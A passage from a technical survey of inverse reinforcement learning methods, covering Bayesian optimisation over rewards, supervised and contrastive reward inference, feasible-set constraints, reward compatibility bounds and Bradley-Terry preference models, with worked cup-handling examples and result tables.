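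An error in a rare action's probability affects more of the estimates if that action is also the reference action. In the one-state example, suppose the classifier estimates the second action's probability as 10% instead of 20%. Then $V$ rises from 16.09 to 23.03, and the first reward from 1.386 to 2.197. The error of 0.69 in the log-probability becomes an error of 6.9 in $V$ because it recurs at every future step. GenPQR's error bound accordingly grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the part that comes from the classifier also grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that no action's probability falls below some fixed minimum.

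A careful demonstrator violates that assumption, often for the actions that matter most. If dropping the cup is worth 10 less than placing it, then under the model a drop occurs about once in 22,000 decisions. A few hundred demonstrations without a drop are just as consistent with a difference of 100. Hotz and Miller's original approach works better in this case if the features are right, because its reward has only a few parameters and data on common choices can therefore inform the estimates for rare ones.

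With continuous actions, the rare actions are those in regions that the expert's data don't cover. The diffusion policy's gradients are most accurate close to the expert's actions, because adding more noise blurs the distribution. In the tilt example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would double the variance and halve the gradient. When Chen and colleagues increased the noise eightfold, success on the small maze fell from 98% to 68%. But with little noise, the network isn't trained on distant actions, and the second stage averages $\exp Q$ over all actions, including these. If $Q$ should be 0 everywhere but the network outputs 5 for an unexplored tenth of the range, $V$ is $\log(0.1\,e^5 + 0.9) \approx 2.76$ instead of 0. Actions that lead to that state then look worse than they are.

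Gaps in the data also make it hard to estimate from gradients how often the expert chooses one option over another. Suppose an expert carries the cup to the left of a box 70% of the time and to the right 30% of the time, never straight toward it. The gradients near each route describe the best way to pass on that side, but comparing the two sides would require following the gradient across the gap, where there are no demonstrations. A classifier with "left" and "right" as its two actions could estimate the frequencies directly from the number of demonstrations on each side.

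## Surrogates and trained inference networks

Recovering rewards from an expert's choice frequencies often takes thousands of demonstrations. A learner with only ten usually has to go back to running a solver on candidate rewards, but it can try fewer of them. It can use past solver results to predict which reward to try next, or it can run the solver before anyone gives a demonstration and train a model that infers a reward from new behaviour.

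### Bayesian optimisation over rewards

In IRL, each solver call gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under one reward function. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses these results to fit a surrogate, a model of the likelihood that takes almost no computation to evaluate. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the likelihood under untried reward functions from its values under tried ones. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is larger for reward functions far from those tried.

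The learner uses the surrogate to choose the next reward by expected improvement. Let $L_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest negative log-likelihood so far, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the predicted mean and standard deviation for a candidate. The expected improvement is

$$\sigma\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{L_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Suppose the best value so far is 100. A candidate with a prediction of 98 ± 1 has an expected improvement of 2.0, and one with 104 ± 10 has 2.3. The learner tries the second, although it will probably turn out worse, because it has more chance of being much better. It then calls the solver for that reward, computes the true likelihood and refits the surrogate.

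The predictions depend on the kernel, a function that specifies how similar the likelihoods of two rewards should be. A standard kernel is $\exp(-\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, which treats rewards as similar if their parameters are within a distance of about $\ell$. This works badly for IRL because adding 5 to every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing the behaviour. The learner would therefore waste solver calls on rewards equivalent to ones it has already tried.

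Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards by their effects. For each demonstration $\tau$, they generate a set $\mathcal{F}(\tau)$ of random trajectories with the same starting state and length, and compute

$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau) + \sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{F}(\tau)} \exp R_\theta(\tau')}.$$

The partition function $Z(\theta)$ would divide every term, so it cancels without the auxiliary draws that double Metropolis-Hastings needs. A constant added to every reward also cancels, because the trajectories have equal lengths. Shaping cancels almost completely when trajectories are long, because they share a starting state and discounting shrinks the final state's term. With ten demonstrations, each reward function becomes a list of ten such numbers, and the standard kernel compares the lists.

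The projection can also assign nearly the same value to rewards that it should distinguish. If a demonstration scores 10 more than each of five random trajectories under one reward and 20 more under another, $\rho$ is 0.9998 for the first and even closer to 1 for the second. The demonstration might be optimal under one reward and far from optimal under the other, but random trajectories rarely include the better alternatives that would reveal this.

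The table gives the share of runs that reached the expert's return and how many iterations they took. The grid task has three reward parameters. The other task uses the road network of Borlänge, Sweden, with 20,199 states, three learned weights and artificial drivers.

| Method | Grid, success | Grid, iterations | Roads, success | Roads, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, new kernel | 70% | 16.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
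| Bayesian optimisation, standard kernel | 50% | 30.0 | 80% | 9.5 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80% | 630.5 | 80% | 98 |
| AIRL | 70% | 70.4 | 100% | 80 |
| Guided cost learning | 40% | 277.5 | 80% | 375 |

Bayesian IRL is the relevant comparison for solver calls, because an iteration of AIRL or guided cost learning only partly trains a policy. Bayesian IRL took 39 times as many iterations as Bayesian optimisation on the grid and 49 times as many on the roads. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because Bayesian IRL's PolicyWalk sampler can start each solver call from the previous policy, while Bayesian optimisation can move between distant rewards. Bayesian optimisation also has to run the solver on some initial rewards before it can fit a model, which matters when the iteration count is as low as two.

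A higher likelihood didn't always mean a better reward. In a task where a robot's gripper had to reach a target, the reward had two parameters, a distance from the target and a penalty for exceeding it. By iteration 11 the learner had found a small distance, which makes the robot go to the target. By iteration 90 it had found a larger distance with a higher likelihood, which let the robot stop well short of the target, and the success rate fell. Using fewer solver calls can't fix this, because the problem is in the likelihood itself.

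### Inference from summaries

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, had already combined a Gaussian process with Bayesian optimisation to infer rewards when the learner doesn't see the trajectory. In their example, someone knows how long Alice's commute takes and wants to infer what scenery she likes. Computing the exact likelihood means summing over every route that would take that long, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

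The approximation solves for the best policy under a candidate reward, simulates trips with it, and measures how far the simulated durations are from the observed ones. The Gaussian process models this discrepancy. On grids small enough to run the exact method, the approximation recovered the rewards about as accurately as the exact method did. It used 200 solver calls for two reward parameters and 600 for three.

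They also applied the method to people searching for an item in a computer menu, using only how long each search took. The model had three unknowns: the duration of each glance, the time to select an item, and the chance of remembering the menu. The first two act as reward parameters because the model penalises time. Inference called the solver 1,000 times, and each call ran reinforcement learning on 5 million simulated searches, for a total of 5 billion. The fitted model predicted an average search time of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, compared with 970 in the data. It was less accurate about behaviour it hadn't been fitted to, predicting 3.1 eye movements per search when people made 2.2.

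### Surrogates with many parameters

All these problems had two or three unknowns, and more unknowns would make the surrogate much less useful. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski initially set $\ell$ to 10% of each parameter's range. If two rewards differ by that much in each of $d$ parameters, the standard kernel gives them a correlation of $e^{-d/2}$, which is 0.37 for two parameters, 0.22 for three and 0.007 for ten. For the 37 cost weights in Mehrdad and colleagues' robot arm task, the correlation is about $10^{-8}$, so a solver call would give almost no information about other rewards, even fairly close ones.

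A larger $\ell$ helps only if the likelihood changes slowly. The $\rho$ kernel helps if many directions in reward space don't affect behaviour, but the learner still has to search the full space for the next candidate. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest searching a lower-dimensional subspace that contains most of the important variation. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

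### Solving for rewards in advance

Bayesian optimisation starts again for each demonstrator. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead solves for a set of rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$ in advance and records the states and actions of an agent that follows each one. The likelihood of an expert's state and action under a new reward $R$ is then a weighted average over the stored samples:

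$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}.$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward behind sample $j$, and the kernels $K$ and $K'$ give more weight to samples with similar behaviour and similar rewards. Suppose agents with tilt penalties of 1, 2 and 3 keep the cup upright 50%, 70% and 85% of the time. For a penalty of 2.2, a Gaussian $K'$ with a width of 0.5 gives an estimate of 72%.

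A Monte Carlo sampler can use this formula to explore thousands of rewards without calling the solver. Each evaluation compares the expert's data with the stored samples, so evaluations get slower as the collection grows. The stored rewards also have to cover the whole space, because nobody knows yet what the demonstrator will want. This method therefore makes most of its solver calls outside the promising region, whereas Bayesian optimisation can concentrate on that region. A grid with ten values per parameter would need 100 solver calls for two parameters and 10 billion for ten.

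### Supervised reward inference

A neural network can learn to map behaviour to rewards without a likelihood formula. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on many tasks with known rewards and then applies it to new tasks. AVRIL also trains a network to output rewards, but it starts from scratch for each set of demonstrations.

For each training task, the data contain some behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One part of the network compresses the behaviour into a vector that represents the task. Another part takes that vector and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions.

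This works without a Boltzmann model because the best prediction under squared error is the average reward given the behaviour. Return is a sum of rewards, so a policy that maximises return under the average reward also maximises expected return over all the rewards the person might have. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches this optimum with unlimited data if training finds the best network, the network can represent the answer, and the labelled states cover the environment. But the average hides uncertainty. A state certain to be worth 0 gets the same prediction as one equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, so a cautious robot couldn't tell which to avoid.

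In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point or carry an object there. The network usually trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. In the hardest version, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal. The scores below measure average closeness to the goal, where 0 is no closer than at the start and 1 is at the goal. Each cell gives the score for reaching, then for carrying. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for carrying.

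| Training tasks | 100 labels per task | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.78 |

The network also inferred a carrying task from gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up, and policies trained on the resulting rewards scored 0.82. GAIL, AIRL and behaviour cloning scored zero or less on both kinds of demonstration but, unlike the network, they had no labelled tasks from which to learn what a gesture or a circle in the wrong place meant. The comparison therefore shows the value of the labels more than a weakness in those algorithms.

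Inferring a reward takes one pass through the network, but training a policy on that reward still takes reinforcement learning. Each policy for carrying needed 10 million environment steps. For reaching, one policy that takes the task's list of numbers as an input could serve many goals. When the labelled states did not cover regions the agent later explored, the agent sometimes found places where the predicted reward was wrongly high and stayed there.

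A variant that predicts the goal's three coordinates instead of a reward needed much less data. With 80 training tasks, it scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for carrying, using the simulator's scripted policies to act. It works only if the designer knows the task is to bring something to a point.

### Contrastive goal inference

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, make the same assumption about goals but need no labels or demonstrations for training. If each reward $r_g$ corresponds to a goal state $g$, the posterior after a demonstration is

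$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\big)}{Z_g}.$$

The partition function $Z_g$ accounts for how easily an agent can collect reward for each goal. Wantlin and colleagues give an example of the error that can result from omitting it. An agent starts in state 1 and wants to be in state 2. Each attempt to move succeeds half the time, and once the agent reaches state 2, it stays there. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent spends two thirds of its discounted time in state 1. Inferring reward from time spent in each state would therefore suggest that the agent prefers state 1, although an agent with that preference would never have tried to leave. At the more usual discount factor of 0.99, the same mistake occurs only if each attempt succeeds about 1% of the time or less.

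Their agent learns the posterior by practising. In each round of training, it does the following:

1. Choose the state that it has visited least as a goal, and try to reach it.
2. Train a critic to distinguish states that follow an action from states in other trajectories, which shows how likely the action is to lead to each goal.
3. Use the critic to improve a policy that takes the goal as an input.
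4. Train an inference network $q(g \mid \tau)$ to predict the goal from the agent's own behaviour.

The practice trajectories are samples from $p(\tau \mid g)$, which is already normalised by $Z_g$, so the network can learn from them without anyone calculating $Z_g$. If only a few goals lead the agent through a certain place, the network learns that passing through it is strong evidence for one of them. Wantlin and colleagues prove that this training objective gives the correct posterior, but only if the practice policy is optimal for its goals and the network can represent that posterior. Their network combines a Gaussian prediction from each step, so the result always has a single peak. If someone reaches towards a gap between two cups, the network may therefore rate the gap as a more likely goal than either cup.

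Training took 20 million environment steps for a two-jointed arm, 30 million for a four-legged robot that had to reach positions, and 600 million for the same robot when goals also included height and velocity. The agent could then infer a goal from one demonstration and act on it without further training or practice. It outperformed two other pre-trained methods and a baseline that copied the expert's action from the most similar state. Most of the experts had learned with the same contrastive algorithm, which made them easier to interpret, but the agent also did better than the other pre-trained methods at imitating experts trained by another algorithm to run, jump and flip. Each policy came from a single training run, so it is unclear how much luck affected the results.

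### When advance training repays itself

If training costs $A$, each new problem then costs $c$, and the alternative costs $b$ per problem, the totals are equal after

$$n = \frac{A}{b-c}$$

problems. The table combines training costs from different experiments with the cup engineer's 200 solver calls and 20 million environment steps, and with the 16 solver calls that Bayesian optimisation needed on the grid. The 1,000 stored rewards are an invented figure. The 5,000 solved examples come from a gridworld test of supervised reward inference, where the network learned from that many pairs of policies and rewards.

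| Advance training | Cost per problem afterwards | Alternative, per problem | Problems to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stored rewards | 1 solver call | 200 solver calls | 6 |
| 1,000 stored rewards | 1 solver call | 16 solver calls | 67 |
| 5,000 solved examples | 1 solver call | 200 solver calls | 26 |
| 5,000 solved examples | 1 solver call | 16 solver calls | 334 |
| 30 million practice steps | 0 steps | 20 million steps | 2 |
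| 600 million practice steps | 0 steps | 20 million steps | 30 |

The answer depends heavily on the method used for comparison. The engineer's cloned starting policy reduced training to 2 million steps per problem, which raises the last two figures to 15 and 300. Practice never saves environment steps compared with an offline method such as AVRIL, which uses none. Supervised reward inference also saves no steps compared with AIRL on the carrying tasks, because both used 10 million steps per task.

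Human time can be the larger burden. Schwarzer and colleagues took their labels from a simulator that already knew the rewards. If a person needed five seconds per label, the 80,000 labels used to score 0.79 on the reaching task would take 111 hours, and 12.8 million would take nearly 18,000 hours. If the network then saved 45 one-minute demonstrations per task, it would take 148 tasks to save as much time as even the smaller set of labels required.

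### Unfamiliar people and rewards

These calculations assume that the network works equally well on every new problem. The guarantee for supervised reward inference covers only behaviour from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained on demonstrators who circle the mirror image of their goal would send the robot to the wrong side of the table if a new person circled the goal itself, and nothing in its output would reveal the error. IRL with a solver can also misinterpret such a person, but it calculates the demonstrations' probability under the inferred reward, and a very low probability would be a warning.

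Contrastive goal inference trains without human data, so it needs no assumptions about how people behave in that data, but it interprets everyone as if they were the agent. Suppose a person with a stiff shoulder moves the cup in a wide arc. The agent would only move that way to reach something along the arc, so the method may infer a goal there. Its rewards are also limited to goals in the state space that the designer chose. A final cup position cannot represent a preference about the whole path, such as keeping the cup level throughout.

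## Constraints in place of a likelihood

Contrastive goal inference and the Boltzmann methods both depend on a model of how people behave. A learner can instead accept any reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. This test assigns no probabilities to behaviour, so it needs no partition function.

### Ng and Russell's constraints

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_a(s)$ list the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and number the actions so that the expert always takes $a_1$. The values of the expert's policy are $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.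 The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average:

$$\big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Suppose a cup is either upright or tilted, and an arm has two actions. "Level" leaves the cup upright and "tip" leaves it tilted, whatever its position before. If the expert always levels the cup, the values of the two actions differ by $R_{\text{up}} - R_{\text{tilt}}$, so the constraints reduce to $R_{\text{up}} \ge R_{\text{tilt}}$. Writing rewards as $(R_{\text{up}}, R_{\text{tilt}})$, they allow the sensible reward (1, 0), but also (0, −100), (5, 5) and the all-zero reward, which no demonstration can rule out.

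If the expert instead tips upright cups and levels tilted ones, the constraints require each state to be at least as valuable as the other, so only constant rewards satisfy them. Any constant reward gives every policy the same return, so the zero reward is never the only solution, although Komanduru and Honorio describe problems in which it is.

Ng and Russell choose a reward with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, with a cap on each reward. In the first cup example, if $\lambda$ is below 2, it sets both rewards to the cap, with opposite signs. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it sets both to zero. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every gap to be at least 1 and minimise the total size of the rewards.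 This excludes constant rewards, but (1, 0) and (0, −1) still tie for the smallest total size.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as linear constraints

These constraints assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. In 2024, Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, developed a version for recorded data. It describes behaviour by its occupancy, the discounted share of time spent on each state and action:

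$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The return of a policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is then $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. Planning means maximising this sum over the occupancies that the dynamics allow, which is a linear program. Every linear program has a companion with the same optimal value, and this one's companion looks for a function $v$ that satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

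Any such $v$ gives an upper limit on the return of every policy. The expert is therefore optimal exactly when some $v$ satisfies these inequalities and the expert's return reaches the limit:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_E(s,a).$$

Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so a solver can find the reward and the values in one program, without an inner loop. The program has one variable for each state and one for each state-action pair, which makes it somewhat larger than a single planning problem. It is practical for a hundred states but not for an arm with 10 million states.

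Let the cup start upright, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the reward now depend on the action too. Fix the reward for levelling at 1 if the cup is upright and 0 if it is tilted. Call the reward for tipping an upright cup $x$ and the reward for keeping a tilted cup tilted $y$. For an expert who always levels, the conditions reduce to

$$x \le 1.9, \qquad x + 9y \le 10.$$

The limit on $x$ ensures that tipping the cup and then leveling it doesn't increase the total reward, and the limit on $x + 9y$ ensures the same for tipping the cup and leaving it tilted. These constraints allow $x = 0$ and $y = 1.1$, which gives a tilted cup more reward per step than an upright one. The demonstrations can't rule out this reward because they never include a tilted cup.

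Comparisons can fill such gaps. A trajectory's return is a sum of rewards, so a person's preference for $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$ becomes another linear constraint:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t^1, a_t^1) \;\ge\; \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t^2, a_t^2).$$

Suppose the person watches two one-step clips that start with a tilted cup, and prefers the one in which the arm levels it. This preference adds the constraint $0 \ge y$, which rules out the misleading reward. The constraint doesn't assume any particular rate of mistakes, but one wrong answer can exclude the true reward unless the program allows some slack, whereas a Boltzmann model would treat that answer as noise.

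For recorded demonstrations, Kim and colleagues estimate the occupancies and transitions by counting. Errors in the counts could make the expert's own behaviour look impossible, so they relax the constraint that links occupancies to the dynamics. If the $N$ demonstrations cover the environment well enough, the expert falls short of optimal by an amount of order $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$ under any reward in the resulting set. With 100 states and 4 actions, reducing this shortfall to 0.1 would take about 40,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

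A learner that needs only a policy can use a similar program. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming*, used one to find policies up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods.

### Choosing from the feasible set

Researchers call the rewards that pass the optimality test the feasible reward set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give a formula that generates it for tasks of fixed length. With discounting, the equivalent is

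$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ is zero for the expert's actions and can be any non-negative number for the others. The terms in $V$ are potential-based shaping. $A$ is the cost of each action that the expert avoids. The Boltzmann model estimates this cost from how often the expert makes the mistake, but here nothing determines it.

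The main objection to this approach is that a set of rewards doesn't determine how an agent should act. In a new environment, two rewards in the set can make opposite actions optimal. Even in the original environment, an agent that picked the zero reward would have no reason to prefer any action over another.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three approaches. "Best-case" methods pick one reward from the set, which may not lead to the right behaviour. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises loss under the least favourable reward. This policy can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the set. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy that does this is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid.

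The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it favours some policies. In the version of the cup example with rewards for states only, this prior gives "always level" and "always tip" a probability of one half each, and the other two policies zero. Lazzati and Metelli instead put limits on the values and advantages that a reward produces, chosen so that every policy is equally likely. Positive and negative values of $V$ then cancel in the average, which leaves a short formula for each model of the expert:

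| Expert | Average reward, up to scale |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for other actions |
| Soft-optimal | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann over $Q^*$ | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

Computing these averages takes no solver calls or environment queries, and finding a policy for one takes a single planning run. If the model of the expert is right, that policy is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment.

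The averages are less convincing in a new environment. The soft-optimal average is the log of the expert's policy, and that reward had the largest error in the GenPQR comparison. It also rewards commands regardless of their effects. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid and reversed the direction keys in the new environment. The average reward produced much the same behaviour as a policy designed to copy how often the expert took each action in each state. The simulations didn't score either policy against a true reward, so they don't show that the average serves the expert's goals. The average does answer the objection, because it determines what the agent should do, but that is close to repeating the expert's actions.

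### Imperfect demonstrators

Additional data offer a better way to narrow the set, and even poor demonstrators can help. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ falls short of optimal by at most a known amount $\epsilon_k$. The equation for the expert's return then becomes an inequality:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \le \epsilon_k.$$

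All the demonstrators share the same $r$ and $v$, so each one adds a single constraint and can only shrink the set of possible rewards. From the rewards that remain, the method picks the one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy, such as one that acts at random.

The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward. With the new method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their mistakes. In a similar test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, the new method ranked a correct response above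 a nearly correct one 75% of the time with five demonstrators. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32% over all numbers of demonstrators, worse than guessing.

The shortfall is a lenient measure, because a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. Choosing the reward with the largest advantage over the baseline discourages constant rewards, but a low shortfall still doesn't show that an agent trained on the reward would use the portals.

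The method also depends on $\epsilon_k$, which people rarely know. A value that is too small can exclude the true reward, while one that is too large excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose bound and tightening it while checking the results. Their theorem guarantees that a new demonstrator shrinks the set, but only if $\epsilon_k$ is below the share of time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. Once earlier demonstrators have covered 100 pairs, this threshold is at most 0.01. The grid experiment used 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't explain its success.

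### Reward compatibility

The learner doesn't have to choose from the set if someone else proposes a reward and the learner only tests it. But requiring the expert to be exactly optimal would reject rewards that are almost right. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^E(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best possible return under $r$ and $J^E(r)$ is the expert's return. A lower score means a more compatible reward, and every reward in the feasible set scores zero.

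In their example, an expert chooses a muffin worth 1 over a cake worth 0.99 and a bad soup worth −1. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is outside the feasible set but scores only 0.01. A reward that assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to both the muffin and the cake scores 2. However, a reward that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the soup and −1 to the cake also scores 0.01, because an expert who always chooses the muffin doesn't reveal whether they prefer the cake to the soup.

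The score also depends on scale, since halving every reward halves the score. A low score therefore means only that the demonstrations don't strongly contradict the reward. Compatibility is much more useful for checking a reward that an engineer already has reason to think is correct than for finding one.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment and records transitions, without using the demonstrations. Then, for each proposed reward, it estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations and the best possible return by planning with the recorded transitions. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to experts whose return falls short of the best possible by an amount within a known range, and to learners that can't explore.

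### How many queries theory requires

Lazzati and colleagues prove how many queries are enough for CATY-IRL to estimate the score within $\epsilon$. In the table, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

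| Problem | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, a few given rewards | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Finite states, any reward | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP, any linear reward | $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ |

With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an error of 1, testing any reward takes about 320 million exploration episodes, or 6.4 billion environment steps, compared with the cup engineer's 20 million. Halving the error would take four times as many episodes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst environment with finitely many states, though most real environments are probably easier. A linear MDP with 10 features also takes about 320 million episodes, even if it has 10 million states.

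The figures for expert trajectories are looser. The formula gives 3.2 million trajectories for this example, but a standard bound on averages gives about 3,000 at 95% confidence for one reward chosen before seeing the demonstrations.

The number of expert queries needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least linearly with the number of states $S$, even in a linear MDP where the learner can query the expert in any state. The expert's choice in a single unseen state can change which rewards are feasible. Compatibility avoids this problem because a state that the expert seldom visits has little effect on the expert's return.

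Other results depend on how well the data cover the environment. Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, close to the lower bound they prove. Komanduru and Honorio report that the number of samples grows with $S^2$, but they also divide this number by the smallest probability of reaching a state in one step from the start. That probability can't exceed $A/S$, so the number of samples grows at least as fast as $S^3/A$.

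For the average reward of an optimal expert, Lazzati and Metelli's method needs about $\log(S/\delta)/p$ demonstrations, where $S$ is the number of states, $p$ is the chance that a demonstration includes the expert's least-visited state, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 states and $p = \delta = 5\%$, this is about 152 demonstrations. For a soft-optimal expert whose rarest action has a probability of 5%, their bound for an error of 0.1 is about 69 million demonstrations, because the learner has to estimate the logarithms of small probabilities.

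These bounds don't include solver calls. The expert's return under a proposed reward is a simple average, but the best possible return is a maximum over all policies. One policy that clearly beats the expert is enough to reject a reward, while accepting one requires evidence that no such policy exists. Getting that evidence means finding a suitable $v$ for every state, which is a planning problem. The linear program avoids separate planning runs only because it solves for $r$ and $v$ together. Testing 200 rewards with CATY-IRL would require exploring once but calling the solver 200 times.

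## Comparisons and the choice of questions

Comparisons avoid the solver calls that CATY-IRL needs. When a person says which of two trajectories is better, the learner only has to evaluate those two. The normaliser in the Boltzmann model then has two terms, instead of a term for every possible trajectory.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With $\beta = 1$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

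$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_1)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau_1) + \exp R_\theta(\tau_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R_\theta(\tau_2) - R_\theta(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

Suppose the reward is $-w$ times the total tilt of the cup, and a person compares two motions with total tilts of 2 and 5. If $w = 0.5$, the returns are $-1$ and $-2.5$, and the person prefers the steadier motion with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2.5})$, or about 82%. In practice $w$ is unknown, and the learner estimates it from the person's choices. If the person judges ten pairs with these same tilts and picks the steadier motion eight times, the most likely $w$ solves $1/(1 + e^{-3w}) = 0.8$, which gives $w = \log(4)/3 \approx 0.46$.

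This calculation needs no policy, transition model or environment steps. With several features, it becomes a logistic regression on the differences between feature totals. A neural network can also learn a reward by gradient steps on the same formula. The learner runs a solver only once, at the end, to get a policy. Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models, does not learn a separate reward. If the person had picked the steadier motion all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising with $w$, so learners usually add a prior or a penalty on large weights.

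Comparisons can also help to separate rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, which demonstrations can't do. Without discounting, shaping adds $\phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \phi(s_{\text{start}})$ to a trajectory's return, which changes the predicted preference between two clips that start in the same state and end in different ones. But this works only if people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. Suppose two clips have collected the same reward, but in one the cup has stopped just above the table and in the other it is still across the room. The model predicts a 50% chance of either answer, whereas many people would choose the clip that is closer to success. The learner would then wrongly infer that this clip had collected more reward.

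### Ranked demonstrations and Bayesian REX

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), from 2019, applies the Bradley-Terry model to demonstrations of varying quality. A network learns a reward under which each demonstration has a higher return than those ranked below it. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs. The ranking can come from a person, from recording a learner as it improves, or from adding increasing noise to a policy.

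The learned reward can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. Suppose three demonstrations have total tilts of 10, 6 and 3, and the person ranks them from worst to best in that order. Maximum-entropy IRL would look for a reward that leads the agent to match their average tilt, about 6.3. A reward fitted to the ranking penalises tilt, so an agent that optimises it will reduce its tilt below 3 if it can. This extrapolation is useful if less tilt is still better below 3, but none of the data can confirm that.

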